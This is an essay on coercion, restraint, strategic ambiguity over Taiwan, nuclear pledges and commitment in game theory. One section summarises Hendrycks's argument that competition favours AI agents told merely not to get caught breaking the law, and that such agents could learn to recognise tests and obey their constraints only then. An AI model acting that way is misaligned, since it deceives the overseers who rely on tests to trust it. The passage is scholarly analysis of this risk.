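Military superiority made China's threat more credible but its assurance less credible. Overall, it made respondents more willing to concede, because the effect on the threat was larger. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible without significantly weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. This is evidence against the common worry that restraint after a concession looks like weakness. The two effects seemed independent, since the researchers found no sign that restraint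 mattered more when China was stronger.

The effects are modest, and the respondents were members of the public rather than officials. Cebul and colleagues repeated the analysis with 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree, as a rough substitute for policymakers. In this group, a restrained record had about a 50 per cent larger effect on willingness to resist. China's military superiority no longer had a significant effect, though this may be because the group was small. A more basic problem is that the China that pressed Vietnam had been more aggressive as well as less reliable, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken agreement.

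### The assurance dilemma

The survey finding on military superiority is an example of a wider problem. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) begins with the poor record of American threats, which have succeeded 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Pauly, a political scientist, argues that many fail because of an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more credible also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will prevent the punishment. An army on the border shows that its government can invade, but it may also convince the target that the invasion will come even if it complies.

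Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may have other demands backed by the same punishment, so meeting one does not prevent the punishment. Another country may punish the target anyway. Complying may also reveal something, such as a past violation, that provokes a new threat. A coercer can respond by tying each punishment to a single demand, controlling allies and domestic opponents who might spoil the bargain, and showing the target how much it already knows.

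Iraq in the 1990s is one of Pauly's main cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept economic sanctions on Iraq and required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons that year, along with records that could have proved it. It admitted mainly to what it thought the inspectors already knew. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam Hussein complained to his advisers that he had handed over his weapons and had not received even a piece of bread in return.

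Hussein Kamil, who had overseen Iraqi weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. The Iraqi government could no longer keep secret what he knew, and within days it led inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm. This fits Pauly's claim that targets are more willing to confess what a coercer already knows. But the disclosures included biological weapons work that the inspectors had not suspected, and American analysts took them as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things, as Iraqi leaders had feared.

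In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December. The threat of bombing had been credible, but Saddam no longer believed that compliance would bring relief.

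The case has limits as evidence. In October 1998 the US Congress made removing Saddam official policy, and few rulers would agree to their own removal, however credible the assurance. Pauly therefore finds the assurance dilemma most useful for explaining 1993 to 1998. He also acknowledges his theory doesn't explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade and had given him little reason to think compliance would prevent it.

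In 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. The invasion of Iraq that year had made American threats more credible, but Muammar Qaddafi responded by asking for assurances. American and British officials kept the talks secret from people who might have wrecked them, and showed the Libyans intelligence about the programme so that a confession would reveal little. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow Qaddafi.

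Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, even though its leaders had watched Qaddafi fall. Pauly attributes this partly to American efforts to separate the nuclear issue from other disputes. A broken assurance may therefore make later ones harder, but not impossible, to believe.

More recent survey evidence suggests that the damage from breaking an assurance depends on who is judging. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Some were also told that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but belief in Japan's by only 0.16. Because the build-up was the same in each case, the experiment can separate the effect of a broken commitment from that of more aggressive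 behaviour, which was difficult in the earlier survey.

The respondents were quicker to hold a broken commitment against a rival than against an ally. This is a problem for a country trying to reassure an enemy, which is likely to judge its lapses most harshly. It may also strengthen the assurance, because a country with more to lose by breaking its word has more reason to keep it. However, learning of the broken commitment did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government, so lost credibility may not always reduce cooperation.

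### What third parties learn from restraint

Respondents in the first survey judged China partly by how it had treated Vietnam. A country that exploits one state's concessions may therefore make other states less willing to concede.

This helps to explain why weak states often defy strong ones. Sechser (2010) notes in *Goliath's Curse* that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. He argues that a weak state may resist because giving in would earn it a reputation for yielding and invite more demands. Finland's decision to fight the Soviet Union in 1939 rather than accept its territorial demands is often given as an example. A strong state could compensate for this harm to the weak state's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that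 make the harm easy to misjudge.

Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. If a weak state thinks a stronger one will keep making demands whatever the weak state does, it gains nothing by conceding and may as well keep what it has. This gives it a reason to resist even if it doesn't expect resistance to impress anyone. Both explanations imply that a strong state would meet less resistance if others believed its demands would stop.

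In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, the political scientist John Ikenberry makes a broader claim about the benefits of restraint. Many neorealists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected American alliances to lose influence after the Soviet Union collapsed. When this did not happen, Ikenberry argued that these scholars had paid too little attention to how institutions bind their members.

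The argument starts with a country that has just won a major war. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Joining institutions that limit how it can use its power makes it less able to dominate them, and it also becomes less able to abandon them if those institutions commit it to defending the weaker states. In the terms of the earlier sections, the leading state is bound not to attack its partners and to respond if someone else does. It gives up some freedom of action, and in return other states have less reason to combine against it.

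In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of a later book, Ikenberry describes how the Western powers bound themselves together in this way after the Second World War. West Germany and Japan, former enemies of the United States, became its partners and eventually had the world's second- and third-largest economies.

According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, such accounts are nostalgic and leave out the violence, coercion and compromise that were also part of the postwar order. The objection matters because the United States offered its partners protection and access to markets while accepting limits on its power, and their loyalty may have owed more to these benefits, or to fear of the Soviet Union, than to American restraint. The alliances survived the Soviet collapse, so fear of the Soviet Union is probably not the whole explanation,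 but their survival doesn't separate the effect of restraint from the effects of protection and market access.

Otto von Bismarck's foreign policy is an older example with a similar ambiguity. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, he took no Austrian territory, and he later committed Germany to treaties meant to reassure its neighbours. Cebul and colleagues credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. Austria became Germany's ally, while France, which lost Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, remained hostile. The contrast fits the argument for restraint, although Austria also wanted German support against Russia.

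Third parties can also limit how much restraint is safe. Schelling imagines two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Each would be safer if both were slower to shoot, because they might otherwise shoot each other. But either may also meet a burglar, and a burglar who knows the watchmen will hesitate has more time to shoot first.

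## The case for keeping options open

People who want governments to keep their options open worry that an opponent who knows which responses a defender has ruled out can safely do anything that only those responses would have prevented.

In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the United States should not let an enemy know in advance when, where and how it would respond to aggression. President Donald Trump took a similar position in November 2025, when an interviewer asked whether American forces would defend Taiwan. "I can't give away my secrets," he replied (CBS News, *Trump said Taiwan "never came up" in meeting with China's Xi*). He added that he didn't want to be "one of these guys that tells you exactly" what will happen (The Washington Times, 2025).

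In the 1960s the US Department of Defense made it something of a principle to have plenty of options for responding to enemy moves. Schelling called this a good principle but thought the opposite was good too, because some options are an embarrassment. He believed when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone has noticed an option that the defender forgot to close off. Anyone arguing for flexibility therefore has to show that a known limit is more dangerous than a known way out.

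### Advancing to just short of the line

One danger of a known limit is that an opponent will take everything it allows. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

This is called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

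A government using these tactics might stop a convoy or fly over a border. If it meets resistance, it says the incident was accidental or unauthorised. If it meets none, it repeats the action on a larger scale, and each unanswered step becomes a precedent. Carrying out the threat never looks reasonable to the defender. Schelling notes that a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across the line.

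Maass finds that salami tactics appeal more to a government when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, quick seizures are easy, and the government can calm fears that it will take more later. The last condition complicates the previous section's argument, because an assurance that keeps a frightened opponent from attacking can also keep a victim from resisting in time.

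An opponent can also get around a commitment with slow pressure. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley, and this worked. The French had bound themselves to resist an attack, and Truman put pressure on them without attacking.

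### Hiding the line

Suppose an opponent can take any amount of a disputed territory, from 0 to 10, and the defender will fight if the opponent takes more than a certain amount. If the opponent knows that this limit is 5, he takes just under 5 and there is no fight. The defender can try to prevent him from taking that much by not revealing the limit.

Now suppose he thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If he crosses it, he gets no territory and loses 6 in the fight. When he takes an amount x, the chance that he has crossed the line is x/10, so his expected payoff is x(1 − x/10) − 6(x/10), or 0.4x − x²/10. This is highest when x is 2, so he takes 2 and has a one-in-five chance of a fight. His expected payoff falls from almost 5 to 0.4.

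A defender that hides its line gives up less territory, but it has to fight one time in five. If a fight means a loss of F, its expected loss is 1.6 + F/5, compared with about 5 when the line is known. Hiding the line is worthwhile only if F is below 17. If the fight could become a nuclear war, the defender would do better to make the line known and accept the loss of about 5.

One reply is that the defender need not set its known line at 5. If it announces a line at 2 and the opponent believes it, he takes just under 2 and nobody fights. A line at 1 would be better still for the defender. A defender has no need to hide its line if it can place it freely and make the opponent believe in it.

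The difficulty is making the opponent believe that the defender will fight at the line it announces. Suppose the defender would lose 4 in a fight. The opponent knows it would rather lose 1 or 2 than fight, so he ignores a line announced at 1 and takes almost 4. To hold a line below 4, the defender has to bind itself to respond, for example with a tripwire.

Hiding the line doesn't remove this problem. The opponent stopped at 2 because he thought the defender might fight over 1. If he works out that the defender would never fight over less than 4, he knows the line is between 4 and 10, and he can take 4 without risk. Ambiguity prevents small encroachments only if the defender might respond to them unreasonably. Schelling saw this and suggested that a country that can't get a reputation for honouring its commitments in every detail might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable.

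Salami tactics also work against a hidden line. Suppose the line could again be anywhere from 0 to 10, but the opponent advances in very small steps and keeps his earlier gains even if a later step starts a fight. Once he has safely reached x, the chance that the next step crosses the line is the size of the step divided by 10 − x. Since he loses 6 if a fight starts, he gains on average by continuing as long as 10 − x is more than 6, so he stops at 4 rather than 2. The overall chance of a fight doubles to two in five.

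A fight hurts both sides in these examples, which is why a known line can be better for the defender. In a zero-sum conflict, letting the opponent see one's choice first never helps, as the next section shows.

### Strategic ambiguity over Taiwan

American policy on Taiwan has long relied on not saying exactly what would bring a military response. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles announced that an attack on the island of Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it was part of an attack on Taiwan itself. The United States has been similarly vague about Taiwan since 1979, when it moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year doesn't require the United States to intervene if China invades, but makes it American policy to ensure that Taiwan can defend itself (Fortune, 2025). Presidents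 of both parties have avoided saying whether they would send forces.

This "strategic ambiguity" is supposed to deter two governments at once. The chance that the United States would fight gives Beijing a reason not to attack, and the chance that it would not gives Taipei a reason to avoid declaring independence, which could provoke an attack. A firm promise to defend Taiwan would deter Beijing more but Taipei less. A report covered by the Taipei Times (2022) argued that such a promise "would undercut deterrence, rather than enhance it". If American troops were also stationed on the island, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was committed to Taiwan's permanent separation from China and would support Taiwan's politicians whatever they did.

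Whether a promise would make Taiwan reckless depends partly on public opinion, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Taiwanese public opinion on the Chinese and US military presence* reports a survey experiment from October and November 2020, which found that people in Taiwan were less sensitive to China's military presence in the strait but had become more supportive of formal independence. This gives some support to the worry about recklessness. In another survey, from November 2019, Alastair Iain Johnston and three colleagues asked people in Taiwan to imagine a Chinese attack under randomly assigned conditions. Writing in War on the Rocks, they broadly endorsed strategic ambiguity, but a reply on the same site argued that their results supported a clear commitment instead.

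Doubt about American help can also weaken Taiwan. Polls consistently show that Taiwanese support for higher defence spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on the belief that the United States would intervene. Hass, Blanchette and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Strait crossroads*, warn of a spiral in which Taiwan loses confidence in the United States and invests less in its own defence, which makes American help even less credible.

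Matthew Turpin argues for a clear promise to defend Taiwan in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. In the early 1980s, China was a weak partner against the Soviet Union and could not realistically take Taiwan, so the United States could be vague at little risk. China now has the world's largest navy and regularly practises attacking or isolating the island. Turpin thinks its leaders would attack only if they believed the United States was unable or unwilling to stop them, and that ambiguity encourages them to think it is unwilling. Even so, a promise might not achieve much alone. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, the United States would have to do a lot before making one, and should tie any change to specific reforms of Taiwan's defences.

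China is using something close to salami tactics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* describes a growing campaign of "grey zone" pressure (hostile acts short of war), including flights into Taiwan's air defence zone and coast guard operations. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) attributes this kind of pressure to ambiguity, arguing that blurred red lines give China more reason to test them.

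The hidden-line example suggests a different explanation. The ambiguity mainly concerns whether the United States would fight if China attacked Taiwan. Hardly anyone expects the United States to go to war over a coast guard patrol, so China can send one at little risk. A clear promise to resist an invasion wouldn't change that. David Sacks, who contributed to *Cross-Strait crossroads*, suggests that the United States answer each increase in pressure with more military help for Taiwan and for other countries that have territorial disputes with China. This resembles Schelling's advice to attach a small penalty to each small step.

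Jennifer Kavanagh would end the ambiguity by ruling out American intervention. In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, she points out that a possible commitment to Taiwan carried little risk in 1979, when American forces dominated the strait, but has since become far more dangerous. She would make Taiwan responsible for its own defence by 2030 and help it buy weapons until then. Some experts who discussed her plan objected that if Taiwan isn't worth the risk of war with a nuclear-armed China, the same might be true of other American partners in the region. The United States would then have to draw a new line and convince China that it would defend it.

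American policy on Taiwan became less clear in 2026. Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and said afterwards that they had discussed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in great detail". A month later the sale was still unresolved, according to Arab News' *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (2026). Trump also described arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip and said he didn't want to fight a war 9,500 miles away. The former American diplomat Chas Freeman, interviewed in 凤凰网's *特朗普的言论意味着对台政策发生重大转变？* (2026), said it was too early to call this a major change, but that strategic ambiguity was turning into strategic hesitation.

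After Trump and Xi met again in September, the American ambassador to China said that policy on Taiwan had not changed. In *楊宏基觀點》沒賣台也不挺台 美國繼續玩「戰略模糊」搏取最大利益*, the Taiwanese columnist 楊 (2026) saw this as ordinary strategic ambiguity and defended such ambiguity as a calculated way for the United States to keep the choice for itself. Jacques deLisle was more critical, writing in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) that events since the spring had produced an "unstrategic ambiguity".

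Several critics distinguish ambiguity from inconsistency. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that ambiguity is stable only if what the United States does is fairly predictable from what it signals. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned before the May summit that contradictory signals could make America's friends fear abandonment and its adversaries conclude that they could act with impunity. Uncertainty alone does not deter the attacker in the earlier example, because he holds back only if he puts the chance of retaliation above 3/8. Estimates of 1/2 and 1/4 both leave him uncertain, but only the first deters him.

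In *Cross-Strait crossroads*, no contributor wanted to leave American policy as it was. Hass and colleagues conclude that supporters of clarity and ambiguity disagree mainly about how Beijing interprets American signals, and that the debate can't be settled without better evidence. The peace since 1979 doesn't settle it, because China was too weak to invade for much of that time.

### Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first

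The nuclear version of this dispute is about whether a government should rule out one kind of attack by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. China has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States never has.

Opponents of a no-first-use promise say that an adversary would then know it could attack with conventional, chemical or biological weapons without risking a nuclear response. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review considered a no-first-use policy and rejected it for a similar reason, citing the damage that competitors' non-nuclear weapons could do. Supporters reply that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe anyway, so giving it up would lose little and would make an adversary less likely to strike first out of fear.

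People often cite the 1991 Gulf War as an example of successful ambiguity. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Bush had privately decided against a nuclear response, but he didn't tell Iraq this. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, but its forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the ambiguous threat prevented at most one of the acts it covered.

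Caitlin Talmadge, Lisa Michelini and Vipin Narang (2024) found in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* that adversaries tended to believe a no-first-use pledge only if relations were already fairly good or if the country making it was unable to strike them first. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because an adversary that doesn't believe a pledge will not feel much safer, but also has no new reason to think it can attack without risking a nuclear response.

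### Tests of the madman theory

Strategic ambiguity leaves an opponent unsure what a reasonable government will decide. A leader can go further and try to seem unreasonable, so that opponents believe threats no sensible person would carry out. Richard Nixon called this the madman theory, according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman.

Schelling had described the idea several years earlier, with an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks freely past the London police because he carries a bomb in his pocket and they believe he would set it off. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling accepted that such displays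 could work, but he didn't want American deterrence to depend on them, and he thought 50 billion dollars a year should buy the country "something a little less idiosyncratic".

These examples don't really show the value of being unpredictable. The police leave the chemist alone because they are sure what he will do if they seize him. His apparent madness makes his commitment to respond credible. But if a leader might do anything, his opponents can't be sure that giving in will protect them.

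Nixon tried the madman theory in October 1969, when he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert that he expected the Soviet Union to notice. He hoped to alarm Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) reconstructs the episode and concludes that the alert did not produce the result he wanted.

Larger studies are somewhat more favourable. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, Roseanne McManus (2021) compared leaders' reputations for madness with their success in disputes. She found that such a reputation generally made it harder to deter challenges, and that in a crisis it was sometimes harmful but could help under certain conditions. In earlier case studies, she argued that a leader gains most from seeming to have extreme preferences about one issue, which is much closer to Conrad's chemist than to general unpredictability.

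Joshua Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but significantly reduced the leader's support at home. Survey respondents don't have to decide whether to risk a war, so their answers are weaker evidence of how governments would behave. Together, these studies suggest that a reputation for extreme determination on one issue can help, but they give little reason to cultivate unpredictability in general.

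### Competition between AI systems

An opponent can exploit a constrained party's known limit, but the party may also lose out to rivals that have no such limit, even if none of them ever confronts it. Hendrycks (2023) makes this argument about artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give AI agents broad goals along with constraints. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints, like the second, to do better in general "because they have more options". The second agent may seldom break the law, but it can when doing so is useful and nobody will notice. Other companies then copy the more successful agent or lose business to those that do.

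Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates wherever systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, and that AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions. Even a small advantage could then have a large effect. If 1 per cent of agents have weak constraints and their numbers grow 5 per cent faster per generation than the rest, they will be the majority after about 95 generations. That many human generations would take many centuries, but Hendrycks suggests that an AI generation could eventually take only minutes.

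Military competition could have the same effect. Hendrycks imagines leaders who think that giving AI systems more power carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of them. They may accept that risk if an enemy has already given its AI systems more power and they are certain they will lose a war unless they do the same. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the selection argument and emphasises that this kind of competition can favour traits most people consider immoral.

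The claim about options is correct if an agent's constraints don't affect how others behave, because an extra option then can't make the agent's best choice worse. In Schelling's examples, the constraints do affect how others behave. Lenders avoid a company that nobody can sue, and customers might avoid an agent that would cheat them whenever it could. A later section describes a formal model that uses this kind of reply to Hendrycks.

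The reply is weaker if nobody can tell the two kinds of agent apart, and Hendrycks gives reasons to expect that. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. An AI agent might similarly learn to recognise tests and follow its constraints only during them. It would win the trust that a constrained agent deserves and still have the extra options.

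Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends regulation and constraints built into AI systems, and suggests that cooperative AI agents, with human help, could band together against any that try to seize power. He wants developers to prepare for this early by building systems that make cooperation between agents transparent. But he warns that such a group could turn against humans, and that it would be useless against a single agent stronger than all its members combined.

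## When commitment pays, according to game theory

A constraint may stop a party from doing what it would otherwise do, and it may also lead the party's opponent to act differently. Hendrycks's argument about options concerns the first effect, and Schelling's examples depend on the second.

A little algebra separates the two. Suppose u(a, b) is the defender's payoff when the defender does a and the opponent does b. Without the constraint they do a0 and b0, and with it they do a1 and b1. The constraint then changes the defender's payoff by

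u(a1, b1) − u(a0, b0) = [u(a1, b1) − u(a1, b0)] + [u(a1, b0) − u(a0, b0)]

The last bracket is the direct effect, which is what the defender would gain or lose if the opponent carried on as before. The other bracket is the response effect, which comes from the opponent's switch from b0 to b1. If a0 was the defender's best reply to b0, the direct effect is zero or negative, so a constraint can benefit the defender only if the response effect is larger than the direct loss.

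In the earlier example of two frightened countries, both strike and each gets 4. If one of them visibly gave up the ability to strike and the other struck anyway, the restrained country would get 0, so the direct effect is −4. But the other country would then prefer to hold, which raises the restrained country's payoff from 0 to 10. This response effect of +10 makes the overall gain 6. A greedy opponent would strike as before, so there would be no response effect and the restrained country would lose 4.

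### Whether opponents push harder or ease off

An opponent may also respond to restraint by becoming more aggressive. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each firm's profit on every unit is 30 minus their combined output. Each firm's best output is half the difference between 30 and its rival's output, so both produce 10 and earn 100. If one firm visibly limits itself to 8 units, the rival expands to 11 and the first firm earns only 88. The direct effect is −4 and the response effect is −8.

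If the firm instead binds itself to produce 15 units, the rival cuts back to 7.5. The extra output would lower the firm's profit by 25 if the rival didn't react (the direct effect), but the rival's cut raises it by 37.5 (the response effect). The firm therefore gains 12.5 by committing to be more aggressive.

Competition over prices works the other way. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 400 units, minus 200 for every dollar of its own price, plus 150 for every dollar of its rival's. Without commitment, both charge $1.60 and each earns $512. If one shop commits to charging $2 and its rival stays at $1.60, the first shop earns only $480. But the rival now earns the most by raising its own price to $1.75, and the first shop then earns $525. The first shop gains $13 by giving up the option to undercut, and the rival gains about $100, so restraint can pay even when it helps the other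 side more.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents a classification of such cases that the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published in 1984. Actions are strategic complements if each side does best to respond to more of the other's action with more of its own, as with the shops' prices. They are strategic substitutes if each side does best to respond with less, as with the firms' outputs. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the example of the electronics company Philips, which in 1982 had to decide whether to build a compact disc plant in the United States. A large plant might have kept its rival Sony out. But if toughness from Philips would have made Sony tough too, Philips would have done better with the "puppy dog ploy", staying small so that its rival did the same.

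### Why fewer options cannot help in a zero-sum conflict

Restraint helps the defender only if it gives the opponent a reason to choose a response the defender prefers. In a zero-sum conflict it never does, because whatever is better for the defender is worse for the opponent.

The proof begins with what a player can guarantee. For each way of playing, including random mixtures of actions, find the player's payoff if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The highest of these worst-case payoffs is the player's guarantee. Now take away some of the player's options. Every way of playing that remains was available before, since the player could always have given the missing options zero probability. The best worst case in the smaller collection therefore can't be higher than the best in the larger one. If S is the full set of options and T is a smaller set within it, then

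max over mixtures on T of min over b of u ≤ max over mixtures on S of min over b of u

This inequality holds in every game, including chicken. Zero-sum games are special because the opponent's most damaging reply is also the best one for him. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the relevant theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff one player can guarantee himself equals the lowest payoff the other can hold him to. A player facing a capable opponent should therefore expect only the payoff he can guarantee. In chicken, the most damaging reply to a driver without a steering wheel is to crash into him, but the other driver doesn't want to crash.

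In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The first player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random with equal odds. If he can only show heads and the second player knows it, the second shows tails every time and the first loses 1 each time. Heads does as well as tails against an opponent who chooses at random, so the constraint has no direct effect and the whole loss comes from the second player's response.

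Announcing a strategy in advance can't help in such a game either. A player who announces heads gets −1, and one who announces an even mixture gets 0, which he could have guaranteed without announcing anything. Conitzer makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where it is foolish to commit to rock but harmless to commit to choosing each option a third of the time. Committing to the even mixture does hurt against a poor player. If the opponent always plays scissors, the committed player wins only a third of the time, when he could have won every time with rock.

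### What a leader can gain

In other games, a player may gain by committing first. In game theory, the leader is the player who commits, and the follower is the player who sees the commitment and responds. Conitzer uses the following game, with the leader's payoff on the left.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

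Playing R is like trusting the leader, and playing U is like taking advantage of that trust. If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives her 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays L, so both get 1.

If the leader can bind herself to D, the follower's best reply is R and the leader gets 2, even though D is never her own best reply. The direct effect of committing is −1, because D would give her 0 instead of 1 if the follower still played L. The response effect is +2, because the follower switches to R. Just saying that she will play D achieves nothing, because she would still want to play U when the time came, so the follower would play L.

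She can do better by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose she plays U with probability p. The follower then expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so he prefers R as long as p is below 1/2. When he plays R, the leader's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he plays R but only 0.5 if he plays L. She can get as close as she likes to 2.5 by playing U slightly less than half the time. For example, she gets 2.49 at p = 0.49.

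The even mixture has the same response effect as D (+2), but its direct effect is only −0.5. The leader gives up just enough of her freedom to change the follower's response. Part of her gain comes from the follower's loss, since he now gets 0.5 instead of 1.

The follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tosses a coin and shows him the result before he moves, he plays L when she is committed to U and R when she is committed to D. She then gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would get by committing to D.

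In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir (2010) proved that when the leader in a two-player game can commit to any mixed strategy, her set of possible payoffs is at least as high as the set she could get in equilibrium if both players moved at once. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which both players follow private recommendations that neither has a reason to disobey.

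The main idea of the proof is that the leader can always commit to the strategy she would have used in the simultaneous game. The follower's old reply is still one of his best replies, so she does at least as well as before, and she may find a better commitment. But the follower may have several equally good replies, some of them worse for the leader, so the theorem compares sets of payoffs. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), an earlier report by the same pair, notes that apart from such special cases the leader's payoff is a single number.

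Committing first can also get both players out of a bad equilibrium. In Myerson's game, where each player chooses to be friendly or aggressive, both can be stuck with a payoff of 20 even though mutual friendliness would give them 50 each. A player who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets only 40, so if one player visibly commits to being friendly, the other does best by being friendly too.

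Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Suppose Anna wants to eat with two friends who care only about eating with each other. If all three expect to meet at the Italian restaurant, they do. If Anna has already paid there and cannot change her plans, her friends could both go to the Thai restaurant and be just as happy, while she eats alone. Committing to what she would have done anyway no longer protects her, because her two friends can settle on a different plan.

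### Constraints that the leader did not choose

The theorem applies to a leader who can commit to anything she likes, including what she would have done without a commitment. It does not cover a player whose constraint someone else chose. In matching pennies, a leader who could choose her commitment would play heads and tails with equal probability and break even on average, but one whom someone else has bound to heads loses every time.

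Having some choice of commitments may not be enough. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who must choose from a fixed menu of commitments. In one example, two identical firms would each produce about 455 units and earn about 124 if neither could commit (one unit of output or profit in the paper is 1,000 here). The leader must first publicly commit either to producing more than 125 and up to 333 units, or to producing an amount outside that range.

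The wider choice can leave her worse off, even though it still allows her to produce 455. If she takes it and the follower expects her to produce only 125, he will produce about 729. Her best reply would be about 226, but she has ruled that out, and the best amount she can still choose is 125. The follower's expectation is therefore correct, and she earns about 24. To avoid this, she picks the narrower range, produces 333 and earns about 81.

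That is a third less than she would have earned with no power to commit. This bad result isn't inevitable, because the game also has an equilibrium in which she takes the wider range and both firms produce 455. Bizzotto and colleagues point out that if she also had the option not to commit, she would be guaranteed at least her lowest equilibrium payoff without commitment.

A business that uses an AI agent is often in a similar position. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that Google lets developers adjust its Gemini models' filters for harassment and hate speech but always blocks certain core harms, and that OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither developers nor users can override. The business can choose between models and adjust some of their settings, but it can't write or remove the fixed rules. AI companies adopt many of these rules to prevent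 harm, for example by forbidding help with bioweapons, and not to influence someone's next move in a negotiation. The theorem gives no reason to expect that such rules will also be good commitments for the business, since that depends on how its opponents respond.

The rules may still be worth having if opponents don't respond to them at all. A constraint's direct effect can be positive only if the defender wasn't already making its best reply, which may be true of an AI model. A clever user might talk a model into helping with an attack, which the developer would consider a mistake. A rule that prevents this mistake benefits the developer even if the attacker has never heard of the rule. This gain comes from preventing bad decisions, so Schelling's theory isn't needed to explain it.

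### Publishing the odds of a patrol

A defender can follow Dulles's advice and still make its policy public if it hides the time and place of each action, as guards do.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night. A burglar gains 4 by robbing the first when it is unguarded and 2 by robbing the second, and he loses 3 if he meets the guard at either one. If the guard is known to watch the first warehouse every night, the burglar robs the second and gains 2. If the guard instead chooses at random each night and watches the first warehouse 58 per cent of the time, the burglar's expected payoff is 4 × 0.42 − 3 × 0.58, or −0.06, from trying the first and 2 × 0.58 − 3 × 0.42, or −0.10, from trying the second. Both payoffs are negative, so he does better to stay at home.

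The owner can print the 58 per cent on a sign outside without weakening the protection, as long as the guard's location on any given night stays secret. The sign may even help, because without it a burglar might wrongly believe that the guard always watches the first warehouse, and try the second.

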